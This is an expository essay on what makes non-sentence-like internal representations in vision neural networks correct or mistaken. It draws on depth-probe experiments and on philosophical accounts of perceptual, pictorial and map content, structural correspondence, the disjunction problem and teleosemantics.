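# When neural network representations without sentence structure can be right or wrong

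## What is a representation without sentence structure, and what would make it correct?

Artificial neural networks that process images pass through many internal states between picture and output, and researchers commonly describe these states as representations of the scene. Here, a representation is an internal state that stands for something. Many such states in vision networks look more like a map, a picture or a row of gauge readings than a sentence, which makes it hard to say what would count as an error in them. Speakers of a language know roughly what would make a declarative sentence true or false, but there is no such shared understanding for an internal state with no subject or predicate. Philosophers of mind, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on this problem, often with different ideas of what counts as a representation.

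### A corridor and a grid of distances

A neural network takes in a photograph, such as one of a corridor with a door at the far end, as an array of pixel values and processes it in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These numbers are the network's activations for that photograph, and researchers usually treat the activations at a given place in the network as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Many current vision networks follow the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Such a network cuts the image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the sequence of vectors with a transformer, an architecture that was already standard for text. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels yields 1,024 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in 32 rows and 32 columns, and the network computes a vector for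 every patch at every layer.

Suppose that at one layer this grid tracks distance, so that the vectors for the near floor differ from those for the far door in a regular way, and the difference grows with the number of metres. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report something close to this in *DINOv3*. They froze an image encoder's weights and fitted a linear transform (roughly, a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector) to predict depth from the final patch vectors. On NYUv2, a standard set of indoor scenes with measured depth, the root mean squared error was 0.309. Under the same procedure, it was 0.372 for the encoder's predecessor, DINOv2, and 0.494 for SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images with accompanying text. Such a layer holds a grid of long vectors rather than a list of distances, but a simple calculation recovers distance from them fairly well, and "grid of distances" is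 shorthand for that.

Now let the door stand eight metres from the camera, and let the calculation give five. Is the network wrong about the door?

In philosophy, the vehicle of a representation is the internal state itself, here a pattern of numbers. The content is what the vehicle means, here that the surfaces in view lie at certain distances. The target is the thing or scene we assess the representation against, and the correctness condition is how the target must be for the representation to be right. For the sentence "the door is eight metres away", the vehicle is ink or sound, the target is the corridor, and the content is a proposition. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a proposition, on one standard view, as a structured entity that is composed of concepts and can be true or false. The sentence is correct if the door is eight metres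 away.

The sentence also has structure. Its parts are separable and have distinct roles, so a speaker can keep the predicate and swap the subject to make a claim about the window. No part of the corridor grid stands for the door separately from its distance, or for "eight metres away" separately from a particular place in the picture. Chalmers nevertheless counts states of this kind as true or false, including a mouse's map-like representation of places and a bee's sensing of its surroundings. He suggests specifying their contents as spatial structures, or as sets of possible worlds (all the complete ways things might be that would fit the state). Philosophers disagree about how a map or a picture comes to have a correctness condition, but few would deny that an ordinary street map can be wrong.

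With a grid, correctness also seems to come in degrees. A value of 7.9 metres for the door is better than a value of five, though neither is exact. If every value in the grid were five-eighths of the true distance, the door would come out at five metres, but the surfaces would still be in the right order from near to far. That grid would be inaccurate if it represented distance in metres but entirely right if it represented only which surfaces lie in front of which, and the numbers alone do not determine which of these it represents.

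Whether a depth estimate is correct also depends on its target, meaning what it is supposed to represent. If the corridor is only painted on a flat wall, the target could be the wall or the painted corridor. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, gathered almost 3,000 scenes of flat artworks and similar illusions and found that leading depth estimation systems were "all fooled". That result treats the physical surface as the target. The same output might be quite accurate if the target were the painted scene. The benchmark in *The 3D Mirage* (2025) makes the choice explicit. Annotators took 468 photographs of chalk drawings, murals and large advertisements and outlined by hand the regions where a nearly flat surface only appears to have depth, leaving out any real objects inside them. The physical surface is clearly the right target for a robot that has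 to cross the pavement, but it may not be for a system that describes paintings.

### Two uses of the word "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding calls this the thinner use of the word and contrasts it with the sense used in the philosophy of cognitive science, where a claim about what a system represents is meant to explain what the system does. Chalmers likewise distinguishes representations from mere internal patterns of activity, because a representation stands for something else. A system can have representations in this stricter sense without having a mind. Chalmers's simplest example is a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees.

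*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways several disciplines use the word "representation" into three levels. At the most permissive level, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it has a non-spurious statistical dependence on. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The middle level also requires that the information be useful for some goal or be in a format that later processing could use. The most demanding level requires that the system use the state, so that changing it would change what happens next. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels as more or less correct, since each serves a different kind of research.

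The choice matters a great deal for correctness, though. The permissive level leaves no room for error, because a statistical dependence can be strong or weak but not mistaken. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the incoming image, and who then reaches to the left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that this person's visual system misrepresents where things are, yet the person's internal states carry just as much information about location as those of someone without the glasses. Likewise, reversing the sign of every value in the corridor grid leaves the information about distance unchanged.

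Harding therefore proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not a definition. An example from language motivates the third criterion. Suppose a network judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it makes sense only if an internal state can mean "verb" when the word is a noun. Similarly, the corridor grid can be wrong about the door only if some state can mean "five metres" when the door is at eight metres.

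A single activation means little on its own. Harding points out that a message is informative only given a scheme for decoding it, and so takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs. The value at the door's patch stands for five metres only because of how such values vary across photographs of many rooms.

What counts as an error may also depend on what training rewarded, which differs between kinds of network. Image classifiers learn from labelled pictures to output a category. Self-supervised image encoders, such as the DINO family, learn from images alone, through exercises that developers construct from those images, and produce activations for other systems to use. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and later encoders like SigLIP 2 learn from image-text pairs to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Image generators produce a picture, usually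 from a written prompt. Vision-language models take in images and text and answer in words, and most of them join an image encoder to a language model. DINOv3's encoder was given no measured distances during training, yet it acquired a grid from which distance can be recovered. This makes it less obvious that the grid has failed at anything when it puts the door at five metres. Theories of representation disagree about where the standard of error comes from.

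### A faithful reading and an accurate state

Researchers can't observe the content of an activation directly, so they infer it, mostly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as distance, from another model's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see what changes downstream. In Harding's notation, the upstream part of a network turns an input *s* into an activation vector *h(s)*, and the downstream part turns *h(s)* into the output. A probe maps *h(s)* to a prediction about *s* and leaves the network unchanged. An intervention replaces *h(s)* with an altered vector *a(h(s))* and runs the downstream part on that. The linear transform in the DINOv3 experiment is a probe.

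So when the probe returns five metres for the door, the error may come from the network's state or from the researcher's interpretation of it. The state may represent the door as five metres away, in which case the state is inaccurate. Or the state may represent the door as eight metres away, or not represent distance at all, in which case the researcher has misread it. A probe's error score does not separate the state's accuracy about the world from the interpretation's faithfulness to the network. The 0.309 for DINOv3 measures the error in the probe's output against measured depth, but not how much of that error arose in the encoder and how much in the probe.

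Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, distinguish three relations among a network, its interpretation and reality. Accuracy relates the network to reality and means that the network's outputs match the facts, which can be checked without an interpretation. Faithfulness relates the interpretation to the network and is tested by interventions. Correctness relates the interpretation to reality and means that the internal mechanism, as interpreted, matches the structure of the world. The question about the corridor grid is closest to correctness, although in ordinary speech we would also call the grid "accurate". We can't compare the content of a state with a corridor until we have assigned the state a content, so any assessment of the grid depends on how good that interpretation is.

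Their test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy is an example of evidence for faithfulness. Their method measures how strongly each unit counts for or against a claim such as "the image depicts a 3". For images of a given digit, they took the 20 units in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer in all cases. Making it output one particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for most digits. These results support the interpretation of the units, but they would support it equally well if the network regularly mistook sevens for ones, because an interpretation can be faithful to a network that is wrong.

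An interpretation can also fit the scene but not the network. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports experiments on a DINO encoder using images altered to remove or preserve particular depth cues, for instance by blurring away shadows or by smoothing surfaces while keeping the outlines of objects. The features most relevant to depth tended to group by the cue they responded to, though some mixed several. A feature that responds to converging lines will correlate with distance in nearly every photograph of a corridor, so a researcher may label it "distance" without meeting a counterexample. The painted corridor would be one, because its lines converge but the wall is flat. The feature's response to it would be wrong if the correct label is "distance", but right if the correct label is "converging lines".

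### Why it matters whether the state was wrong

When a vision-language model answers a question about a picture incorrectly, the error may already be in its internal representation of the scene, or it may arise later. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. In everyday photographs, the object lower in the frame is usually closer, as it was in 76.3% of the clearly separated pairs in their collection. They also rendered scenes in which the lower object was farther away. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in 42.8% of these scenes, which is worse than guessing. But a probe on the model's internal vectors for the same two objects gave the correct depth order in 99.0% of them.

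On that evidence, the model did not get the scene wrong, at least where the probe was reading. Zou and Marttinen then shifted the two objects' vectors apart along the direction the probe had found, always in the depth order that the probe read from the image itself. Correct answers rose to 71.4%. The same procedure raised Gemma-4-12B only from 34.0% to 37.6%, so depth information that a probe can read may still have little effect on the answer.

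One possible reason is format. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) found that a linear probe recovered depth with a mean error of 0.074 at the first layer of Qwen3-VL's language model and 0.907 at the last. A small nonlinear probe still achieved 0.074 at the last layer, so the depth information was still there, but no longer in a format that a linear probe could use.

Knowing where an error arises helps determine how to fix it. The benchmark in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes a task that asks for the exact number of blocks of each colour in objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of the objects, while a probe on the visual features entering its language model did so for 65.0%. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 examples raised the model's own score to 68.6%. The visual features evidently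 already contained most of the information needed for the counts, so improving the vision encoder would not have addressed the main problem.

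## How can a map or a picture be right or wrong without being a sentence?

Philosophers developed accounts of what makes perceptual experiences, pictures and maps correct well before researchers began asking the same about vision networks. Several of these accounts don't require anything like a subject and a predicate. Roughly, they hold that a state has a spatial content and is correct if its target fits that content. They differ on how to describe the content and whether fit comes in degrees. Most of them concern conscious experience or paper maps, so applying them to a grid of activations takes some care.

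### Ways of filling the space around a perceiver

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* explains that many philosophers now use the phrase "the contents of perception" for something like the information in a newspaper story, rather than something like the things in a bucket. The entry then treats these contents as accuracy conditions.

Christopher Peacocke gives an account of this kind in *Scenarios, concepts and perception* (1992). He specifies the content of an experience by the ways of filling out the space around the perceiver that are consistent with the content being correct. The content is a spatial type whose instances are exactly those ways, and Peacocke calls it scenario content.

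In the corridor example, we can treat the camera as the perceiver. The space could be filled with a door at eight metres, with a door at five metres, or with a door at five metres and a cat behind the camera. If the network's state represents a door at five metres and nothing about what is behind the camera, the second and third ways of filling the space fall under the state's type, and the first does not. The state is correct if the way the space is actually filled falls under that type.

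Correctness on this definition is all-or-nothing. A type can be broad, for example by including any door between four and six metres away, but this only makes the content imprecise and doesn't give it degrees of correctness. The state would be correct if the door were 4.1 or 5.9 metres away. It would be incorrect if the door were 6.1 or 60 metres away, and the definition gives no way to rank one of these errors as worse than the other.

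Peacocke introduced scenarios because he thought perceptual experience is more fine-grained than the perceiver's concepts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Nonconceptual Mental Content*). A person can see the exact slope of a roof without having a concept of that slope. Scenarios are therefore attractive for an image encoder, which may track distance without having a concept of a metre. Schwartz and Fresco (2025) defend a similar view in *Mapping content*. They hold that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate are non-conceptual and so unlike beliefs and desires.

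However, Castellano (2018) objects in *Non-conceptualism, observational concepts, and the given* that an experience with only scenario content could not present the circumstances in which an observational concept applies. An example from Ernst Mach suggests where the difficulty might lie. Someone can see the same shape as a square or as a regular diamond. The shape fills the same space both times, so how the space is filled does not alone capture the difference.

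### What a picture is true of

In *Image Content*, Matthen argues that images in perceptual experience, memory and imagination are always of a type of situation. We can describe an image's content as a set of triples, each made up of a kind of object, a feature and a location relative to a point of view. One triple for the corridor might be <door, brown, eight metres straight ahead>. An image can place one thing to the left of another, but it can't by itself pick out London, last Tuesday or a particular door.

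An image can therefore be true or false only if it is an image *of* some actual situation, and Matthen thinks different mental states connect images to situations in different ways. A perceptual experience applies its image to the perceiver's current surroundings. A memory presents its image as fitting some situation in the perceiver's past. When someone merely imagines a unicorn, nothing applies the image to any situation. Matthen holds that the image is then neither true nor false, even if a unicorn somewhere happens to match it exactly.

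Matthen also allows that an image can be more or less true of a given possible world, and that an image someone asserts has both a truth-value and verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth.

This separation of type from target fits the painted corridor, where the same content can be wrong about the wall and right about the painted scene. It also suggests that image generators are a harder case than depth estimators. A generator partway through making a picture of a corridor has no photographed corridor to be right or wrong about, and in that respect its state resembles Matthen's imagined unicorn. We could still assess the state against the prompt or the finished picture, but we would have to specify which.

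### What a map is true of

Maps seem closer to sentences, since they often use arbitrary symbols and even words. In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp examines two formal theories that treat maps as a kind of predication. In Ian Pratt's theory, a symbol at a point on the map is true if the thing it denotes is at the corresponding place in the world. The whole map is true if every symbol on it is true and the area contains no further things of the types shown. Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi start from coloured regions. If blue means water, the blue layer is true when every place corresponding to a blue region is water and no other place the map covers is.

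On both theories, a missing marker means that the thing is absent, so a map that leaves out a post office is false. Camp thinks this is right for published navigation maps but too strict for many others. If someone sketches the route from a hotel to a party and marks one petrol station just before a crucial turn, other petrol stations along the way don't make the sketch wrong. What a blank area represents depends on what the map is for. The same question arises for activations, since a near-zero value for "door" at some patch might mean that there is no door there, or it might mean nothing about doors.

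Camp accepts that the two theories get the truth-conditions largely right for the simple maps they cover, but she objects that they misdescribe how maps have them. She takes propositional structure to have four features. It combines a small number of discrete elements, it can combine elements of almost any kind, it gives those elements unequal roles, and its outputs can be combined again in the same way.

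Camp argues that maps lack most of this. A sentence can attribute almost any property to almost any subject, whereas a marker on a map can only mean that something is at that location. Reordering the words "Bob", "loves" and "Mary" changes the claim they make, and Camp could not find a comparable effect of syntax in maps. She also argues that a map represents many spatial relations together, as a whole. If we treated a map as a list of symbols with coordinates, we would have to infer that the post office is closer to the park than to the grocery store. On a map that relation is already explicit, and moving the post office changes its relation to everything else on the map.

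A map can have content without being tied to a particular place. Camp imagines drawing a plan of the estate she would build if she won the lottery. The plan shows a pond, gardens and a driveway, but has no site or scale. It still rules out some ways the estate could be. Like Matthen's images, it describes a type that many places could fit. Since the plan has no scale, an estate of any size would fit it if the proportions were right.

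Camp notes that we often assess maps as simply true or false, though usually for some purpose and often only in part. She thinks this is more natural for maps than for pictures. We also assess books for accuracy, which comes in degrees, so graded assessment isn't unique to images.

### Four depths, two readings

To compare these accounts, suppose four surfaces lie 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres from a camera, and the internal states of two networks give different readings of these distances. Reading A is 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. Reading B is 1, 3, 2 and 4 metres.

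Reading A doubles every distance, so its errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, and its root-mean-square error is 2.74 metres. Reading B is exact for the first and last surfaces and one metre out for the other two, so its root-mean-square error is 0.71 metres, about a quarter of A's. But A preserves all the ratios between distances and the complete order from near to far, while B swaps the second and third surfaces and so orders only five of the six pairs correctly. Which reading is better therefore depends on whether we take it to represent the distances themselves, their ratios or their order.

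| Content we give the reading | Reading A (2, 4, 6, 8 m) | Reading B (1, 3, 2, 4 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances in metres | Wrong, error 2.74 m | Wrong, error 0.71 m |
| Each distance to within 1 m | Wrong | Right |
| Ratios between the distances | Right | Wrong |
| Order from near to far | Right | Wrong for one pair in six |

Camp's scale-free plan corresponds to the third row. If a state represents only proportions, doubling every value does not make it wrong. We can also measure the error after multiplying each reading by the single factor that minimizes its error. A's error then falls to zero, while B's hardly changes, from 0.71 to 0.70 metres. This score is reasonable for a state that represents distance without a fixed unit, but it would hide the scaling mistake in a state that represents metres.

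Chalmers suggested two ways to specify the content of a mouse's map, as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial structure, and the example also shows how they differ. If we treat the exact distances in A as a set of worlds, the content is every world in which the four surfaces lie at 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres. The actual world is outside this set, so A is false. B is false for the same reason, and we can't tell from the sets alone that B is closer. We could add a measure of how far the actual world lies from each set, but we would have to choose that measure. B is closer by root-mean-square error in metres, while A does better on a count of pairs in the right order.

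A spatial structure represents how the surfaces in a corridor are arranged, so we can ask which of its aspects match the corridor and how closely. But the structure doesn't determine which aspects have to match for it to be right. Someone given the structure "2, 4, 6, 8" can compare its units, ratios or order with the corridor, and needs a further reason to prefer one comparison.

A scenario also differs from a possible world in that it covers only the space around a perceiver, while a possible world is complete. One world may contain thousands of corridors, so a scenario may fit the view from one place in it but not from another. To turn a scenario into a set of worlds, we would have to mark a position and a direction in each world.

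### Is an accuracy condition already a proposition?

Matthen thinks that an asserted image expresses a proposition. If an image represents a way the world can be, we can assess it against any possible world, just as we can assess a sentence. Matthen therefore thinks it is a mistake to contrast image content with propositional content, and that images and sentences differ instead in their vehicles, the forms that carry the content. Grzankowski also thinks that pictures have propositional content but differ from sentences in their vehicles.

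The philosopher Tim Crane argues that pictures are not propositional. According to Camp, his reason is that pictures can only be accurate, and accuracy comes in degrees while truth does not. Matthen reports a second argument from Crane, that no one can assert a picture by pictorial means alone. A portrait, for instance, needs a caption or a gesture to become a claim about someone. Crane takes this as a reason to deny that perception is an attitude to a proposition. Matthen accepts the premise about pictures but rejects the conclusion, arguing that a perceptual experience applies its image to the here and now simply by being a perceptual experience.

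*Non-Propositional Intentionality*, by Grzankowski and Montague, introduces a wider debate about whether every mental state that is about something involves a proposition, as propositionalism claims. The apparent counterexamples it discusses are mostly attitudes, such as Mary's loving Nancy or seeking the fountain of youth. These do not help much with the corridor grid, because a depth reading can be accurate or inaccurate, while it is unclear what would make Mary's love for Nancy accurate. But Grzankowski and Montague also point out that some versions of propositionalism could be true and others false, because they rely on different conceptions of a proposition, and this does apply to the grid.

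If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, then any state with a yes-or-no correctness condition determines a proposition. Camp grants this, but she thinks it makes the question trivial, since sentences, maps and pictures would all count as propositional. A very long sentence could even capture a picture's information by giving the colour of every pixel. Likewise, a sentence with 1,024 clauses, each giving the distance at one patch, could replace the corridor grid. It would convey the same information, but we would still want to know why the two work so differently.

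Camp also considers a stricter test from the psychologist John Anderson, which requires propositions to have truth-values, to have explicit rules of formation, and not to depend on particular marks. Maps, graphs and diagrams also pass that test. Maps fail only when she requires the kind of structure found in predication and similar operations. So Matthen and Camp disagree less than their titles and slogans suggest. A map can have a truth-condition, and in the coarse sense a proposition, without having parts that combine as the parts of a proposition do.

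Crane's point about degrees is harder to answer, though the four depths suggest a partial reply. We can replace a graded condition with a family of yes-or-no conditions, such as "within one metre" and "within two metres". Reading B is right at any tolerance of one metre or more, and reading A only at four or more. This family recovers the ranking of the two readings, but it does so because we chose to measure tolerance in metres at each surface. Measuring tolerance as a ratio would reverse the ranking. Anyone who wants to reduce accuracy to propositions still has to explain which family belongs to the state.

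Even Matthen, who thinks images express propositions, does not think we can readily put them into words. A person can see that a plane is an Airbus A380 from many angles and in many kinds of light, but no one has defined that appearance in terms of simple colours and locations. He thinks we understand poorly, at best, how people get from images to such beliefs.

### When a match between structures gives a state its content

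Peacocke, Matthen and Camp describe the contents of experiences, pictures and maps. We also want to know why an internal state has one content and not another. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) bases part of his answer on structural correspondence, a match between relations among internal states and relations among things in the world.

His definition uses two relations and a mapping. Let *V* be a relation between vehicles, *H* a relation between things in the world, and *f* a function that assigns a thing to each vehicle. There is a structural correspondence if, for every pair of vehicles,

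*V*(*v<sub>i</sub>*, *v<sub>j</sub>*) holds exactly when *H*(*f*(*v<sub>i</sub>*), *f*(*v<sub>j</sub>*)) holds.

Suppose the vehicles are the four depth values, *V* is "has a larger value than", and *H* is "is farther away than". The condition holds for every pair in reading A. It fails for reading B because the second value is larger than the third, but the second surface is nearer than the third.

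But such correspondences are very easy to find. We could say that one value in reading B "outranks" another whenever the first value's surface is farther away. The third value, 2, then outranks the second value, 3, and reading B corresponds perfectly to the order of the surfaces, although we have changed nothing in the network. Shea points out that for any relation in the world and any assignment of vehicles to things, some relation on the vehicles will match. If correspondence alone were enough for content, almost anything would represent almost anything else with the same number of elements, and it would never misrepresent it.

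Shea solves this by restricting both relations. The system's later processing must be systematically sensitive to the relation between vehicles. The relation in the world must matter to the system, given its task functions (outcomes that selection or training has led it to produce). Shea calls a correspondence that meets both conditions exploitable. It fixes content when it also directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

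Shea's main example is the rat hippocampus, where neurons called place cells fire when the rat is in particular locations. That sensitivity alone does not make the cells a map, because it involves no relation between them. But cells for neighbouring locations also tend to activate one another, and when the rat is at rest the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes. Current evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. If a rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence, it relies on a match between co-activation and nearness. On Shea's account, the co-activation of two cells then represents that their locations are close together, and is correct if they are.

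Vervet monkeys provide a contrast. They have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, which usually appear at different heights above the ground. Some relation between the calls corresponds to "higher than", but the monkeys respond to each call separately and don't use that relation, so the calls don't represent height.

For the same reason, displaying a grid in rows and columns doesn't make it a map. Shea discusses how the brain could estimate the distance of an object in focus from the angles of the two eyes. The difference between two firing rates, one for each eye's direction, tracks that distance. This difference is a relation between vehicles, but it represents the object's distance, not a relation between the two eye directions. Shea treats it as a case of useful correlation. The depth value at a single patch may likewise represent distance by correlation. For the grid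 to represent that the door is behind the chair by structural correspondence, later layers would have to use the relation between the depth values for the door and the chair.

Successful training also doesn't guarantee a structure that people would recognise. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, compared small networks trained to categorise faces or colours. The relations among internal states were consistent across the colour networks and matched human judgements of colour. In the face networks, the relations among categories could differ between networks and did not always reflect intuitive similarity between faces.

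### Can similarity be true or false?

In *Anxiety about the internal*, Jacobson objects to inferring content from similarity at all. She criticizes the use of the word "representation" in neuroscience, including in methods that compare patterns of similarity among neural responses. She argues that similarity does not provide bivalent conditions of satisfaction, which are conditions that a thing either meets or fails to meet. For example, two corridors can be more or less alike, but no degree of likeness amounts to truth.

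Dan, a commenter on her post, replies that similarity can still provide accuracy conditions if there is a definite target and a way to measure closeness to it. A toddler's blocky toy is a less accurate model of a given aeroplane than a hobbyist's detailed one, though neither is true or false. Dan adds that we also need rules of correspondence, which specify which relations in the model should match those in the target. For model aeroplanes these are spatial relations, and the colour of the plastic may not matter.

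This reply seems right as far as it goes, and the four depths show why the additions are needed. We can't rank reading A against reading B just by calling them "similar to the corridor". Once we specify the surfaces as the target, order as the relation to match, and the number of correct pairs as the measure, A scores six out of six and B scores five. For a yes-or-no verdict, we can require a perfect score or set a lower threshold to suit a purpose.

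Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, put a yes-or-no condition at the top of the scale. They analyse similarity as a match between two ways of classifying things, such as the typed letters on a page and the characters that a text-recognition program outputs. When the match is complete, the information counts as true, and partial matches allow for degrees of accuracy. However, their definition of a partial match is very permissive, since the classifications need to agree for only some items and types. Reading B meets it easily, and so would much worse readings. Meeting the definition shows that there is a correspondence to measure, but how accurate a reading is depends on the degree of match.

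Jacobson also worries that isomorphism is "cheap and plentiful". One blade of grass resembles another without being accurate about it. She also gives the example of picking up someone else's anger. If the other person was actually feeling strong desire, she would say that the resulting belief about them is false, not that the anger is inaccurate. Dan answers that if an emotion has the function of simulating another person's emotion, it makes sense to ask how accurately it does so. Shea's restrictions would exclude the grass in a similar way, because a blade of grass has no later processing that uses its resemblance to its neighbours.

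Real correspondences are almost never exact, so Shea allows them to hold approximately. A rat may represent two places as one centimetre apart when the true distance is only roughly that, and the approximate match can still explain why the rat takes a nearly optimal route. But allowing approximation makes many different contents possible. Co-activation maps smoothly onto distance in infinitely many ways, each with a different scale, and one could also map it onto coarse categories like "quite close" and "far apart".

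To choose between mappings, Shea looks for the one that best explains how the system came to succeed at its tasks. His rough test is to ask which correspondence, if it held more exactly, would most improve the system's chances of success. If we instead picked whichever mapping fit best, we would often count a mistaken state as correct. Reading A, for instance, would become perfect if we declared its unit to be half a metre.

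Suppose a robot uses the readings only to pick the nearer of two surfaces. Halving every value in A would change none of its choices, but swapping the second and third values in B would correct one. The content is then more plausibly order, and A is right. Now suppose the robot has to stop just short of each surface. Using A, it would drive into all four, and halving the values would prevent this. The content is then more plausibly distance in metres, and A is badly wrong. For some systems, several scales may explain success equally well, and Shea accepts that the content of their states is indeterminate to the same extent.

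## What makes an internal state mistaken rather than merely different?

A structural correspondence involves relations between states, but it can be hard to tell whether even a single state that is either active or inactive is mistaken. Suppose a state in an image network is active for photographs of horses and for photographs of cows at night. We could say that the state means "horse" and is wrong about the cows, or that it means "horse or cow at night" and is never wrong, but sorts animals differently from us.

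### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the rival content, "horse or cow at night", joins two conditions with "or". *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, uses the example to explain why correlation can't settle what a state means. If cows at night activate the state as reliably as horses do, a theory based on correlation gives no reason to exclude the cows from what the state means.

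Imagine a collection of 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show other things. The state is active for all the horses and all the night cows, and for nothing else. There is a horse in 83% of the photographs that activate it, but a horse or a cow at night in all of them. Mutual information gives the same ranking. It measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

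*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* in bits and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Let *Y* be the activity of the state. If *X* is the presence of a horse, the result is 0.469 − 0.078 = 0.391 bits. If *X* is the presence of a horse or a cow at night, it is 0.529 − 0 = 0.529 bits. So anyone who looks for the content that the state carries most information about will choose the disjunction.

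Shea points out that the problem is especially acute for theories that equate a state's content with whatever the state makes more probable, because a disjunction is always more likely than either of its parts. The strongest correlation is also a poor guide to content because an animal may rely on a state that only slightly raises the probability of a predator, since missing a predator could be fatal.

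Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe two attempts to repair the correlational view. In one, Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can be false later. But if no cows at night appeared during learning, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" applied to exactly the same photographs, and the information the state carried then doesn't determine which of the two it represents.

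Jerry Fodor proposed that a concept's mistaken activations depend on its correct ones, but not the reverse. Painted mules may activate someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras activate it. Zebras would activate it even if painted mules didn't, so the concept means "zebra". This would work for the horse state if cows seen at night activated it only because they resemble horses. But if the state responds to any dark four-legged outline, its correlations with horses and with cows both depend on the outline, and neither depends on the other.

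The problem also affects research on trained networks, where researchers often look for a state that is active exactly when something is present. John, one of the two speakers in the LessWrong dialogue, notes that a state that represents horses would fail this test if the network sometimes made mistakes. Researchers might then conclude that the state had several unrelated meanings, when it had one meaning and was sometimes wrong.

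### What the state is for

Many philosophers look for the missing standard in functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. A heart that has stopped beating still has this function but fails to perform it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this isn't their function because the noise doesn't explain why ancestral hearts helped animals survive. Theories that base content on functions are called teleosemantic. If the horse state has the function of being active for horses, then it is in error when it is active for a cow, even if this happens regularly.

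Ruth Millikan's version starts from whatever uses the representation, which she calls its consumer. Shea illustrates it with honeybees. A returning bee dances, and other bees fly in a direction and for a distance that depend on the dance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, this response helped bees survive and reproduce when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means there is nectar there. If the nectar has gone, the dance is false, even if every bee danced and flew as usual.

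The conditions that explain success need not be common. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, even though selection favoured them for doing so. A state may likewise be false most of the time. Baker and colleagues describe a creature for which needless flight does much less harm than failing to flee from a predator. Developers could produce the same effect in a car's horse detector by penalising a missed horse 20 times as heavily as a false alarm during training. The detector would then minimise its expected penalty by activating whenever the probability of a horse exceeds 1 in 21. Most of its activations could be false even though it did exactly what training had favoured. The detector would therefore misrepresent without malfunctioning, which conflicts with the dialogue's description of misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction.

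Karen Neander places more weight on what produces the state. Goldstein and Levinstein report her example of toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects and helped them hunt flies. She takes these states to represent small, dark, moving objects. On Millikan's account, the content would be closer to "food", since food is what made the toad's snapping successful. If the state responds to a small dark pellet moving past, it is correct on Neander's account and mistaken on Millikan's. The same choice arises for the horse state, which could mean "horse" or "dark four-legged outline".

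Networks are trained rather than evolved, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection. They discuss language models, but their argument applies equally to image networks. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its outputs are, so it retains weights that reduce error. Unlike mutations, which are random, these adjustments are made in the direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes establish a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

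Two commenters on the LessWrong dialogue raise difficulties that seem more serious. One supposes that no ancestor ever saw a cow at night. Selection would then never have discouraged the horse state from being active for such cows, so it is unclear why past selection should make that activity an error. The other doubts that selection gives functions to individual parts of a network at all. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to a strange mixture, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, provided there were enough components in a suitable arrangement.

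To deal with the missing cows, the first commenter suggests basing functions on future selection. On this view, the state is malfunctioning now if being active for this cow will lead to a correction. Shea rejects forward-looking functions because almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions. An outcome's later usefulness also can't explain why a system produces it today.

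Shea's notion of a task function has two requirements. First, the system must produce an outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and across a range of relevant conditions. Second, either natural selection must have favoured the outcome, learning must have reinforced it, it must have helped an organism stay alive, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. A network that names animals could satisfy both, since it may recognise horses from many angles and in varied light, and training reinforced the correct names.

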